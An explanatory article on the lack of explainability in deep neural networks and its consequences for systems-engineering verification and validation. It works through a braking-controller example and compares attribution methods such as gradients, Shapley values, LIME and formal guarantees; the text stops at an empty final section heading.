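# The lack of explainability in deep neural networks and its consequences for systems engineering

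## Systems engineering, deep neural networks and the meaning of explainability

A deep neural network is a function made of many layers of simple arithmetic. An automatic training procedure uses examples to set the network's numerical parameters, called weights. Engineers use such networks to recognise pedestrians in camera images, control drones, predict when a machine will need maintenance and stand in for slow physical simulations. A network can perform well even when nobody, including its developers, can explain why it produced one output rather than another. This lack of explainability is why people call these networks black boxes.

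Systems engineering is the discipline of developing a complex product, such as an aircraft or a power station, from an initial need to a working system, and supporting it until it is retired. It developed around components whose behaviour someone could explain, and several of its practices depend on that explanation. A component whose behaviour nobody can explain causes problems for those practices, though not necessarily for others. The easiest way to identify the affected practices is to follow a component that contains no neural network through the process.

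### A braking controller from need to operation

The design of an anti-lock braking controller, for example, starts from drivers' need to brake hard on a wet road and still be able to steer. Engineers cannot test that need as stated, so they turn it into requirements, which are statements containing the word "shall". With figures chosen for illustration, these might be: from 100 km/h, on wet asphalt of a stated friction, the car shall stop within 60 metres, and no wheel shall lock for more than a fifth of a second. Even at this stage, someone could reasonably ask why the limit is 60 metres, and there should be a written answer.

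The next stage is design. A wheel that is about to lock turns too slowly to match the car's speed. Engineers measure this mismatch as slip, s = (v − ωr)/v, where v is the speed of the car, ω the wheel's rate of turning and r its radius. A freely rolling wheel has a slip of 0 and a locked one a slip of 1. Tyres grip best at a slip somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2, so the designer has the controller release brake pressure when slip passes 0.2 and restore it when slip falls back. If the controller released pressure at a particular instant, it did so because slip had passed 0.2, and the designer chose that threshold from a measured curve of grip against slip. Both explanations are short, and an engineer can check them.

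Verification comes next. *System Verification*, an article by Snoderly and Faisandier in the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK, the discipline's online reference work), defines it as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a product fulfils its specified requirements. The engineer picks the element to check, takes the expected result from a reference such as the requirement, obtains an actual result, and compares the two to deduce how correct the element is. For the brakes, this means measuring the distance a car takes to stop from 100 km/h on a wetted track. Besides testing, NASA accepts analysis, inspection or demonstration as proof that a product meets each "shall" statement.

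If the car takes 70 metres to stop, the engineer asks why and checks the slip threshold, the valve timings and the sensor logs. The question matters just as much when the car passes, though this is easier to miss. Snoderly and Faisandier point out that nobody can check every property of a system in every combination of operating conditions, so a project has to select its checks and justify the selection against the risks. Engineers therefore use a few dozen test stops to draw conclusions about millions of others. They rely largely on knowledge of the mechanism to do so. For example, nothing in the slip rule behaves differently at 87 km/h, so they see no need to test at that speed. Verification by similarity, where engineers argue from a comparable component already in use, depends even more on knowing the mechanism. They have to show that the new setting matches the old one in the respects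 that matter, which is difficult without understanding the mechanism well enough to identify them.

Verification checks a product against its written requirements, but those requirements can be wrong, so the product also needs validation. SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)* defines this as confirming that a system can accomplish its intended use, and so meet its stakeholders' requirements, in its intended environment. Stakeholders are everybody with an interest in the product, here drivers, the manufacturer and the road authorities. The two checks use much the same techniques, but Snoderly and Faisandier describe the result of verification as generally binary, while validation may call for a judgement on whether the result is good enough. Validation presupposes that verification has happened, but SEBoK's *System Validation* describes it as running through every stage of the life cycle, and it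 may begin with the stated needs. A diagram from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), the discipline's professional society, pairs the requirements with the question "Are we building the right thing?" and the finished system with "Did we build the right thing?"

The brakes could pass verification and still fail in use. Suppose they meet every requirement on the test track, but the pedal shudders whenever the valves cycle. Some drivers are frightened and lift their foot, so the car stops late. The engineers trace the shudder to pressure pulses from the valves, and can then choose between damping the pulses and warning the drivers.

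Engineers also need to explain a system's behaviour once it is in operation. For example, owners of cars with anti-lock brakes complain of long stops on loose gravel. A locked wheel ploughs up a wedge of stones in front of itself, which helps to stop the car, but the controller keeps the wheel from locking. Engineers who know this can predict that the complaint will recur in deep snow but probably not on wet asphalt, and they know which part of the design they would have to change.

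### What a deep neural network is and how training sets its weights

Suppose the manufacturer replaces the slip rule with a neural network. *Artificial Intelligence*, another SEBoK article, by Brown, McDermott and colleagues, divides modern AI systems into those with explicitly programmed decision logic and those that learn it from data. The second kind is machine learning, which includes deep neural networks.

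The basic part of a network is a unit. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and another number called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear step, commonly one that replaces a negative sum with zero. For example, a unit might receive the speed of the car, 20 metres per second, and the speed at the rim of the wheel, 15. If the weights are 1 and −1 and the bias is −4, the sum is 20 − 15 − 4 = 1, so the output is 1. The output is positive whenever the wheel lags the car by more than 4 metres per second, so an engineer can read this unit as a crude rule for detecting wheel slip.

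A layer consists of many such units that all take the same inputs. Its output is h = max(0, Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights and b the list of biases. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and "deep" means that there are many layers. Without the nonlinear step, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums, so extra layers would add nothing.

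Training sets the weights and biases. Suppose the correct output in the example above was 0.5. The unit gave 1, so the squared error is 0.25. Calculus gives the rate at which this error changes with each setting: 20 for the first weight, 15 for the second and 1 for the bias. Training subtracts a small multiple of each rate from the corresponding setting. With a multiple, or step size, of 0.0001, the weights become 0.998 and −1.0015 and the bias becomes −4.0001. The unit's output drops from 1 to about 0.94, closer to the target.

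In a full network, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates these rates for all the weights in one pass, layer by layer from the output backwards. The computer repeats the adjustment over many examples until the error stops falling. Brown and colleagues call this supervised learning when the examples come with correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the network receives a score instead of correct answers. For example, a simulated car might gain points for short stops and lose them for skids.

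Engineers choose the training data, the number of layers, the measure of error and when to stop training, but they do not choose the weights. So when somebody asks why the new controller released pressure at a particular instant, the design documents contain no reason equivalent to "slip had passed 0.2". The engineers can only point to the arithmetic that produced the output, perhaps several million multiplications.

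In *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, a draft SEBoK article, Pullum holds that the high-level definitions of verification and validation do not change when a system contains AI. Engineers treat the AI element as a subsystem and check it and its interfaces as they would any other. They can still test on a track whether a car stops within sixty metres, but those tests may not show how it will behave at an untested speed, such as 87 km/h. Pullum cites a 2019 survey of engineers by Ishikawa and Yoshioka, who found that high uncertainty about untested inputs was among the leading difficulties of machine learning, since a slight change in the input can radically change the behaviour.

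### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

Pullum defines three terms that recur in discussions of this gap. Explainability is an AI system's ability to express the important factors behind its results, or to give details or reasons for its functioning, in a way humans can understand. Interpretability is the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision, a definition Pullum takes from the computer scientist Tim Miller. Transparency is the need to describe, inspect and reproduce the mechanisms by which the system makes decisions, and to communicate this to the people concerned.

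Under these definitions, explainability is a property of the system, while interpretability depends partly on the observer, and a system can have one without the other. A supplier who discloses every weight and line of code makes the system much more transparent, because the customer can inspect and rerun any calculation, but the customer may still not understand what caused any of its decisions.

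Other authors use the words differently. In *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary AI risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explainability concerns how a system reached a decision and interpretability concerns why. An earlier draft taxonomy of AI risk (NIST, 2021) gave the same three words yet other meanings.

| Term | Pullum (SEBoK) | NIST, risk framework | NIST, 2021 draft |
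|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | The system gives the factors or reasons behind its results | "How" the system made a decision; a representation of its mechanisms | Whether people can easily understand the model's operations |
| Interpretability | How far a person can understand the cause of a decision | "Why" the system made a decision, and what it means to the user | Whether the output helps someone make a meaningful decision |
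| Transparency | People can describe, inspect and reproduce the decision mechanisms | "What happened" in the system | Whether the output suffices to judge compliance |

These differences in definition matter because the words also appear in contracts. A contract might require that a pedestrian detector "shall be explainable". If the supplier delivers, with each detection, a picture highlighting the pixels that influenced it most, it can claim to have met Pullum's definition. A buyer with the NIST framework in mind would have expected an account of the mechanism, which the picture does not provide. Both interpretations are reasonable, so the requirement needs to include its definition of explainability and probably also specify who the explanation is for. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), an international technical specification on explainability, lists the objectives of users, developers,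 system integrators, auditors and regulators separately, and covers explainability at every stage from inception to retirement.

### Four things "explain" can mean

Even with the vocabulary settled, a request to "explain the controller" can be a request for quite different information.

Someone, such as an accident investigator, may want to know why the system produced a particular output, for instance why the brakes released on this car, on this bend, at this moment. For the slip rule, explaining that single event takes one sentence.

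The question may also be *how the model works in general*, over all its inputs. A reviewer needs something like this to decide whether a set of tests is adequate, because it allows a few dozen stops to represent the rest. ISO/IEC's specification likewise divides explanation methods that work after training into local and global ones.

*How it came to be so* is a question about history, such as which data went into training, who labelled it and who approved the result. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, distinguishes explanations of how an AI system was governed across its design and deployment from explanations of what happened in a particular decision. It lists six main types of explanation, including the rationale for a decision, the data used in it and the people responsible. Good records can answer the historical question completely,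 for neural networks as for any other system. But a team could keep every file, rerun the training and reproduce the identical network without knowing why it released the brakes.

Another question is when the network will fail, which matters most for most safety purposes. Brown and colleagues name predicting how an algorithm will behave on unseen data as a central challenge of engineering with machine learning. Engineers can sometimes answer this question without answering the others. Manufacturers rate ball bearings by the running life that nine in ten will exceed, although nobody can say beforehand which flaw will make a given bearing fail. Engineers have relied on such ratings for generations. But a rating holds for loads and speeds like those in the tests, and judging which loads are alike takes some understanding of how bearings wear. It is much less clear what makes two inputs to a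 neural network alike, and much of the disagreement about explainability is over how far the same approach can work there.

A complaint that a network "cannot be explained" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which of these answers is missing and which engineering decision depends on it. For instance, SEBoK ties acceptance of a system to explainable results, and it matters whether that means reasons for individual outputs or a defensible forecast of failures.

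### Networks in the product and networks among the tools

A neural network can be part of an engineered product, like the learned braking controller, or a tool that engineers use to design the product. Suppose a team uses a network to predict the stopping distance of ten thousand candidate brake designs, because a full simulation of each would take hours, and then builds the best one. The finished car contains no neural network, but its design depends on a network's predictions. An engineer has time to question those predictions and can run the full simulation on the chosen design before it is built, whereas the controller's output goes to the brakes without anyone reviewing it.

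Systems engineers use two labels for work that combines AI with their discipline. SE4AI, "systems engineering for AI", means applying systems engineering methods to systems that contain AI. AI4SE, "AI for systems engineering", means using AI to help do the engineering. Brown and colleagues give the examples of advising architects on design options, based on experience with earlier systems, and finding unusual test cases for verification. According to Tom McDermott's introduction to *A Decade of AI and Systems Engineering* (2026), a special issue of INCOSE's magazine, the labels date from January 2019, when INCOSE's annual International Workshop included a workshop on the future of systems engineering. Software engineers use the same abbreviations, with "SE" standing for software engineering, as in *The Semi-Executable Stack* (2026), so a search for either label returns work from both fields.

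Szajnfarber, McDermott and Sitterle, writing in the same INCOSE issue, point out that aerospace and defence systems have contained non-deterministic algorithms for decades, and report that many of their colleagues find the alarm about AI in products overblown or at least misdirected. They suggest that a network whose weights the developers freeze before delivery might go through acceptance testing much as a traditional component does, with the differences appearing during design and after deployment. In their example, one network controls a drone and another classifies its targets. Both kinds can perform very well, but they are fragile when the context changes.

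In 2026 INCOSE describes SE4AI and AI4SE as no longer separable, because AI now augments systems engineering, systems engineering gives structure to AI, and each feeds back into the other. *AI4SE and SE4AI Exploration* (Bank, Herber and Bradley, 2026) describes a community that has moved from foundations to applications and then to large language models. It reports that the community's annual workshop draws over 250 registrants and that five critical research gaps remain.

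## Why a trained network contains no statement of its reasons

Full access to a trained network's weights does not make its decisions understandable, because the weights file contains no explanation of what the numbers mean. For example, it does not record which of them represent something an engineer would recognise, or why each has its value.

### A network small enough to read

Suppose a car's computer has to work out how far apart the speeds of the two front wheels are. Call the left speed x1 and the right speed x2, both in metres per second. A network with two hidden units can do this:

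h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the usual name for the step that replaces negative sums with zero. If the left wheel turns at 3 and the right at 1, then h1 is 2, h2 is 0 and the output is 2. If the speeds are exchanged, h1 is 0, h2 is 2 and the output is again 2. The network computes |x1 − x2|, the size of the difference between the two speeds. An engineer can read h1 as "how much faster the left wheel is" and h2 as the same for the right, but the engineer supplies that reading, since the file holds only a few ones, minus ones and zeros.

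Doubling both weights into h1 gives h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − 2·x2), and halving the weight from h1 to the output gives y = 0.5·h1 + h2. Together, these changes leave the output the same for every input, because doubling a number before the ReLU step has the same effect as doubling it afterwards. At (3, 1), for example, h1 is now 4, half of it is 2, and the output is still 2. Any other positive factor would work equally well. No designer chose the 2s, and they give the left wheel no extra importance, although somebody who found them in the file might think a designer had made it twice as important as the right.

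*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) describes this rescaling and another change that preserves the network's function, reordering the units within a layer. According to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), a layer of d hidden units has d free scaling factors and d! equivalent orders, so a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orders. Reordering preserves the function whatever nonlinear step the network uses, but rescaling does not preserve it for some steps, such as the smooth tanh curve.

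These ambiguities are fairly minor. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* shows that a network can often be recovered up to order and scale, although some networks have further equivalents. A network's weights can vary much more than this. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied two-layer networks without the nonlinear step, for which the mathematics is exact. If the first layer multiplies its input by a table W1 and the second by a table W2, replacing them with QW1 and W2Q⁻¹, for any invertible table Q, leaves the product W2W1 unchanged. In one example, the network had to place items in a hierarchy. The researchers chose weights that made the items' internal values, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant, and the network still gave the right answers on its training data.

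Braun and colleagues also found that most of this freedom disappears if a network has to keep working when its weights are slightly disturbed. Its internal values must then reflect the structure of the task. Requiring the network to tolerate noisy inputs or perform well on new data did not have this effect. Their simulations of nonlinear networks gave the same results. A network's internal values may well reflect its task, but a good test score is not evidence that they do.

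### Features that share units

In the wheel-speed network each unit has one job, but this is often not true of larger networks. A "feature" is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in an image or the language of a sentence. A network can spread one feature over many units, and one unit can take part in many features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Such a unit is *polysemantic*, which does not necessarily mean that training went wrong.

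A leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small networks trained on artificial data. The paper treats each feature as a direction. The values of two units define a point on a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles. In one experiment, training fitted five features into two dimensions, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully present, a reading along its neighbour's direction gives cos 72°, about 0.31, when it should give 0. The network can filter out a small error, but errors add up when several features are present together, so the arrangement helps only if features are rare. The pentagon appeared when each feature was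 absent 90% of the time. When features were common, the network represented the two most important and dropped the other three.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also describes networks trained to compute absolute values, the same operation as in the wheel-speed example. With three inputs and six hidden units, each input got one unit for its positive side and one for its negative side, much as a person would have designed it. With 100 inputs and 40 units, that design could handle only 20 inputs, because each needs two units. When the inputs were often nonzero, each unit still served a single input. When each input was nonzero only one time in a thousand, every unit was highly polysemantic, meaning that it served many inputs, and the network still computed a useful approximation. An engineer who wanted to know how that network handles a particular input would find no unit dedicated to it.

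Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how much of this carries over to full-size networks. They report that some units in image networks do match clean features, but that this seems rare in large language models. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) adds that superposition is distinct from polysemantic units and may cause only some of them. If superposition is common, it is a serious obstacle for engineering. A reviewer who wants to claim that a network will never do a certain thing would like a list of all its features, and with superposition nobody can compile that list by examining the units one at a time. Researchers have tried other methods of recovering the features, with mixed success.

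### The number of cases

For any input, each ReLU unit is either on, with a positive value, or off. As long as the same units are on, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs. The wheel-speed network gives y = x1 − x2 when h1 is on and y = x2 − x1 when h2 is on, and these two formulas explain it completely. Two units could have four on/off patterns, but here they are never both on, and they are both off only when the speeds are equal.

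A network of n units has at most 2ⁿ activation patterns. For 300 units that is about 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This maximum is often cited to explain why networks are hard to understand. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) estimates how many patterns actually occur. For a network with k inputs and at least as many units as inputs, the average is roughly nᵏ/k!, however many layers the units form. The paper proves a bound of this form for networks with random weights. In its experiments, training changed the number little, even on tasks that required the network to memorise random data. By this formula, a network of 60 units has about 1,800 patterns across a two-dimensional slice of its inputs, compared with a maximum of about 10¹⁸.

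This bound keeps the number of patterns manageable for a controller with two or three sensors. But with ten inputs and a thousand units it is already about 10²³, and if the network has more inputs than units, as a small network reading a large image does, the bound is again 2ⁿ, where n is the number of units. Nobody will read through that many cases, although software can sometimes prove a property over all of them. In a sense, each output has an exact reason, since each pattern has its own formula. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the formula is a sum of 784 weighted brightness values, and it holds only for images that produce the same pattern.

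### Trained alike but different in use

So far the different sets of weights have all computed the same function, at least on the training data. Training can also produce networks that agree on every available test and disagree elsewhere. Suppose all the wheel-speed data come from a car driving forwards, so that neither speed is ever negative. This network also fits the data perfectly:

y = 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2)

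This network gives 4 − 3 + 1 = 2 at (3, 1) and 0 − 1 + 3 = 2 at (1, 3). When the car reverses and the sensors report −1 and −3, the original network still correctly gives 2, but this one gives 4. No test on forward driving could have distinguished the two networks. Engineers would know which one to reject if they could read off the rule each had learned.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which is data of the same kind that the developers kept back from training. These models may behave differently under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data. In the paper's best-known experiment, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier that was then a standard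 baseline, and varied only the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices made during training.

On ordinary test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, two copies gave different answers for 51% of images on average, compared with 16% on ImageNet. The size of the effect depended on how the images differed from the ordinary ones. When the researchers changed only the brightness, the standard deviation was 0.3 points.

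Many failures in new conditions have a cause other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training data, so a second training run would probably have produced the same fault, and the remedy was better data. When the training process is underspecified, a second run might produce a network without the fault, but the usual test would not reveal the difference.

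Later work disagrees about how often this matters. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of realistic distribution shifts, supplied training data from several sources for each task. The standard deviation was nearly the same on shifted data (2.6%) as on ordinary data (2.0%) when two datasets with naturally noisier scores were excluded. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that models with higher accuracy on ordinary data often have higher accuracy on shifted data too. In several cases the relationship was clearly linear, though the paper also reports exceptions. But *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) found cases in which models that did better on ordinary data did worse on shifted data, and *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this.

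These results conflict less than they seem to. Models that range from poor to excellent can fall along a straight line even if copies with the same ordinary score scatter widely. An engineer delivering one copy has to worry about that scatter, which still appears in recent systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model six times on 460 hours of clean recordings, starting from identical weights each time. On held-out recordings of the same kind, the six word error rates were within 0.04 points of each other. On Common Voice, another speech collection, they spread over 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error on the familiar recordings had the highest error there. With a larger and more varied training set, the seed had less effect on the gaps in error between groups of speakers, but it still had some.

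Copies of a network can also give the same answer but apparently base it on different evidence. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks and compared those with nearly equal accuracy. Some that gave the same answer for the same input seemed to rely on different parts of it, according to attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed. The researchers caution that different scores do not prove different mechanisms. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes from such findings that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a large set of equally good models, and that another training run could have produced a member that needs a different explanation. Its approach is to fix a library of human concepts before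 training and make every model work through them.

### What code and physics-based models record

In conventional code, the slip rule for anti-lock brakes might include this line:

`slip_limit = 0.2  # tyres grip best between 0.1 and 0.2`

A reader learns from the name what the number is for and from the comment why it is 0.2, and can search the program for every place that uses it. The computer needs neither the name nor the comment. A compiler, which turns code into machine instructions, normally discards the comments, and the result is about as hard to read as a table of weights. But a programmer wrote the readable source code first, and the company presumably still has it. Elhage and colleagues compare the search for features in a network with dividing a program's memory into its variables, a division that the program's source code already contains.

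Code doesn't always record its reasons either. Comments go out of date, and many companies depend on old programs in which nobody remembers why a limit is 0.2. Somebody once had a reason for that limit, and it has been lost. A trained weight has its value because that value helped to reduce the error on the training examples, but nobody ever had a purpose for it that they could have written down.

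Physics-based models get their meaning partly from their units. A simple model of braking gives the stopping distance as d = v²/(2μg), where v is the speed in metres per second, g is gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared, and μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, which has no units. From 100 km/h with μ = 0.7, the car should stop in about 56 metres. If it takes 70 metres, an engineer can solve for μ, which gives 0.56, and then measure the friction of the track with separate equipment. Either the track is more slippery than assumed or the brakes are not using all the grip available, and the engineer can check both.

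A network trained on the same stops might predict the distance more accurately, but its weights cannot be checked in this way. For a difference of 2 metres per second, h1 in the wheel-speed network was 2 before the rescaling and 4 after it, and no instrument could establish which value is right. Any brake engineer would suspect a mistake if μ were 5, whereas no single weight looks suspicious by itself.

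Physics-based models often contain coefficients fitted to data, and different settings can fit equally well. Braun and colleagues note that detailed biophysical models of nerve cells can behave almost identically despite considerable differences in their construction. Units and known physical ranges rule out many wrong explanations but can still leave more than one.

### A language model as a component

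A large language model is a deep neural network that produces text and has billions of weights, so all the difficulties above apply to it. Using one as a component in a larger system adds others. *The Systems Engineering Approach in Times of Large Language Models* (Cabrera, Schooling and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "intellectual debt" for the position of engineers who know that a component solves a problem but not why it gives the outputs it does. The paper argues that the debt spreads to the whole system, because the component's functions and boundaries are unclear and the source of a fault becomes hard to locate.

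For example, a car manufacturer might use a language model to sort drivers' complaints by the part at fault. If the model wrongly files a complaint about long stopping distances on gravel under "tyres", the mistake could come from the written instructions, the reference documents supplied with the complaint, the model's weights, or the program that reads its answer. Unlike the wheel-speed network, which has a single task and turns two numbers into one, the language model accepts any text and uses the same weights to sort complaints, translate manuals and write code. An engineer can ask the model why it chose "tyres", but the same weights generate the reply, which may not match the calculation that produced the choice.

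The manufacturer probably did not train the model, and may only have adapted it through further training, called fine-tuning. Underspecification also arises in fine-tuning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model of 35 billion weights three times, changing only the seed. The model failed to produce the required answer line in 3% to 41% of cases, depending on the run, although the language of its written reasoning was the same in all three. A program that needs that line would rarely fail with one of these models and often fail with another. Safety behaviour can also vary with the seed. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small model trained on the same data scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another on a measure of harmful answers.

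Reasons can also be missing from the instructions, which are written in ordinary language and often incomplete. Submitting a request several times and comparing the results does not reliably reveal that something was left out. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports a test of language models that write programs. For between 50% and 73% of the incomplete requests in one set of programming tasks, depending on the model and version of the test, all ten attempts produced programs that behaved the same way. If an engineer asks for a function that averages the wheel speeds and forgets to mention a failed sensor, ten matching programs may all count the failed sensor as zero.

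## What explanation methods show and how far they can be trusted

A trained network contains no statement of its reasons, so engineers who want one have to produce it afterwards with a separate method. They call the result a post-hoc explanation. Its *faithfulness* is how closely it matches what the network computed. An unfaithful explanation may still seem sensible.

Most of these methods are attribution methods, which give each input a score for its contribution to one output. The wheel-speed network from the previous section is a useful test case because the formula |x1 − x2| fully describes it. With the left wheel at 3 metres per second and the right at 1, the output is 2. Standard attribution methods give four different explanations of that output.

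### Gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input. Backpropagation can compute it, which normally requires access to the weights. Near (3, 1) the network computes x1 − x2, so the gradient is (1, −1). The output rises by 0.1 if the left wheel speeds up by 0.1, and falls by 0.1 if the right wheel does. For an image, the method scores every pixel, and a heatmap of the scores is called a saliency map.

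An engineer can use a gradient to predict how the output will respond to small changes, but the prediction can be wrong for large ones. If the right wheel sped up from 1 to 5, the output predicted from the gradient would be −2, but the network's actual output would be 2. The gradient also doesn't show how much each wheel contributed to the output, since it is still (1, −1) when the speeds are 30 and 1 and the output is 29.

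Some methods therefore multiply each gradient by its input, which here gives (3, −1). These scores add up to the output, so they look like a division of it between the wheels. Integrated gradients is a more careful version. It starts from a baseline, an input chosen to represent the absence of information, and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the actual input. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the formula, where S is the network's output, x the input and x̄ the baseline:

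IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

With a baseline of (0, 0), the gradient is (1, −1) all along the line, so the result is again (3, −1).

### Shapley values and the choice of baseline

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs. The score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

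The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and n is the total number of inputs. The value v(S) is the network's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. So φᵢ is the change in the output when input i switches from its baseline value to its actual one, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs could switch.

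With a baseline of (0, 0), a stationary car, the two speeds can be switched to their actual values in two orders. If the left speed switches first, the output rises from 0 to 3, and switching the right speed then lowers it to 2. If the right speed switches first, the output rises from 0 to 1, and switching the left speed then raises it to 2. The left speed changes the output by 3 or 1, depending on the order, and the right speed changes it by −1 or 1. The Shapley values are the averages of these changes, (2, 0), although the output depends on both wheels.

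A baseline of (3, 3) represents a car driving straight ahead at 3 metres per second. Switching the left speed now never changes the output, because that speed is already 3. Switching the right speed raises the output from 0 to 2, whichever speed is switched first. The values are now (0, 2), so all the credit has moved from the left wheel to the right wheel.

| Method | Scores at (3, 1) | Meaning of the scores |
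|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1) | Change in the output per small change in each speed |
| Gradient times input | (3, −1) | Each speed multiplied by its local rate of change |
| Shapley, baseline (0, 0) | (2, 0) | Shares of the difference from a stationary car |
| Shapley, baseline (3, 3) | (0, 2) | Shares of the difference from a car driving straight at 3 m/s |

All four rows are correct. An engineer who suspects that the right wheel is about to lock probably wants the last row, because it compares the car with one whose wheels are turning normally. But a display that showed only "left wheel 2, right wheel 0" would lead the same engineer to check the wrong wheel. An attribution is therefore incomplete without its baseline.

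The Shapley scores always add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output, but an input with a score of 0 can still affect the output. Calculating the scores exactly for n inputs requires 2ⁿ combinations, so for large n engineers use approximations, usually from a family of methods called SHAP. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, report that a gradient-based version can score hundreds of millions of points in a simulated flow. They describe one application in which researchers used SHAP to find the most important structures in a turbulent flow, then based the reward for a learned flow controller on those structures. They call the resulting control strategy very effective, which supports the explanation better than its plausibility would. They also warn that explanations can be illusory and need validation.

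### Fitting a simple model to the neighbourhood

LIME, another widely used method, needs no access to the weights. It makes many altered copies of an input, runs them through the network and fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum. In the notation of Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, it chooses the simple model g that minimises

Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² π(x′) + Ω(g)

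Here f is the network, x′ an altered copy, π a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω a penalty for using many inputs. One common version of SHAP minimises an expression of the same form, with π and Ω chosen so that the answer approximates Shapley values.

The explanation also depends on how far the inputs are altered. Suppose an engineer alters both wheel speeds by 1, up or down. The four copies are (4, 2), (4, 0), (2, 2) and (2, 0), with outputs 2, 4, 0 and 2. If all four count equally and there is no penalty, the fitted weights are 1 and −1, and the fit is exact. With alterations of 3, the copies are (6, 4), (6, −2), (0, 4) and (0, −2), with outputs 2, 8, 4 and 2. The weights shrink to ⅓ and −⅓, and the simple model gives 4 at (3, 1), where the network gives 2. In two of those copies the right wheel turns backwards while the left one does not. This rarely happens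 to a car, so the explanation of an ordinary situation depends partly on the network's behaviour in rare ones.

If LIME's simple model fits the network well, an engineer may conclude that the network behaves roughly like that model within the range tested. A report that gives the model's weights without the range and the error of the fit doesn't support even this limited conclusion.

### Counterfactuals and guaranteed explanations

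Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a counterfactual explanation as a minimally changed input that would flip the model's decision. Suppose the car lights a warning lamp when the wheel-speed network's output exceeds 1.5. At a left speed of 3 and a right speed of 1, the lamp is on. Lowering the left speed to 2.5 or raising the right speed to 1.5 would turn it off.

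Engineers can check a counterfactual by running the altered input through the network and seeing whether the decision flips, which is a considerable advantage over a heatmap. But several different changes can usually flip the same decision, and some of them could never happen on a road.

The opposite kind of explanation, a *semifactual*, describes changes that would leave the decision unchanged. If each speed reading is off by at most 0.2, the difference between the two readings stays between 1.6 and 2.4, and the lamp stays on. This holds for every pair of readings within that margin of error, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested.

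*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, a method that computes guarantees of this kind for image classifiers. ViTaX takes an image, the size of change to allow and an alternative class that the engineer considers especially dangerous. For example, mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is much more dangerous for a car than mistaking it for a no-passing sign. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the choice between "stop" and "60". Starting from the top of the ranking, it then searches for the longest list of pixels that can all change by the allowed amount while the lowest possible score for "stop" provably stays above the highest possible score for "60". In an illustration with 16 pixels, it tries the first 16, 8, 4, 6 and 5, and settles on 5.

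The engineer may conclude that no change of the stated size to those pixels can make this sign score higher as "60" than as "stop". The guarantee covers one image, and in the version that Wang and colleagues evaluated it covers only the named alternative, so a third class could still score higher than both. ViTaX ranks the pixels with a heuristic, so it does not prove that the listed pixels matter most, only that the decision is stable when they change.

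### Testing whether explanations are faithful

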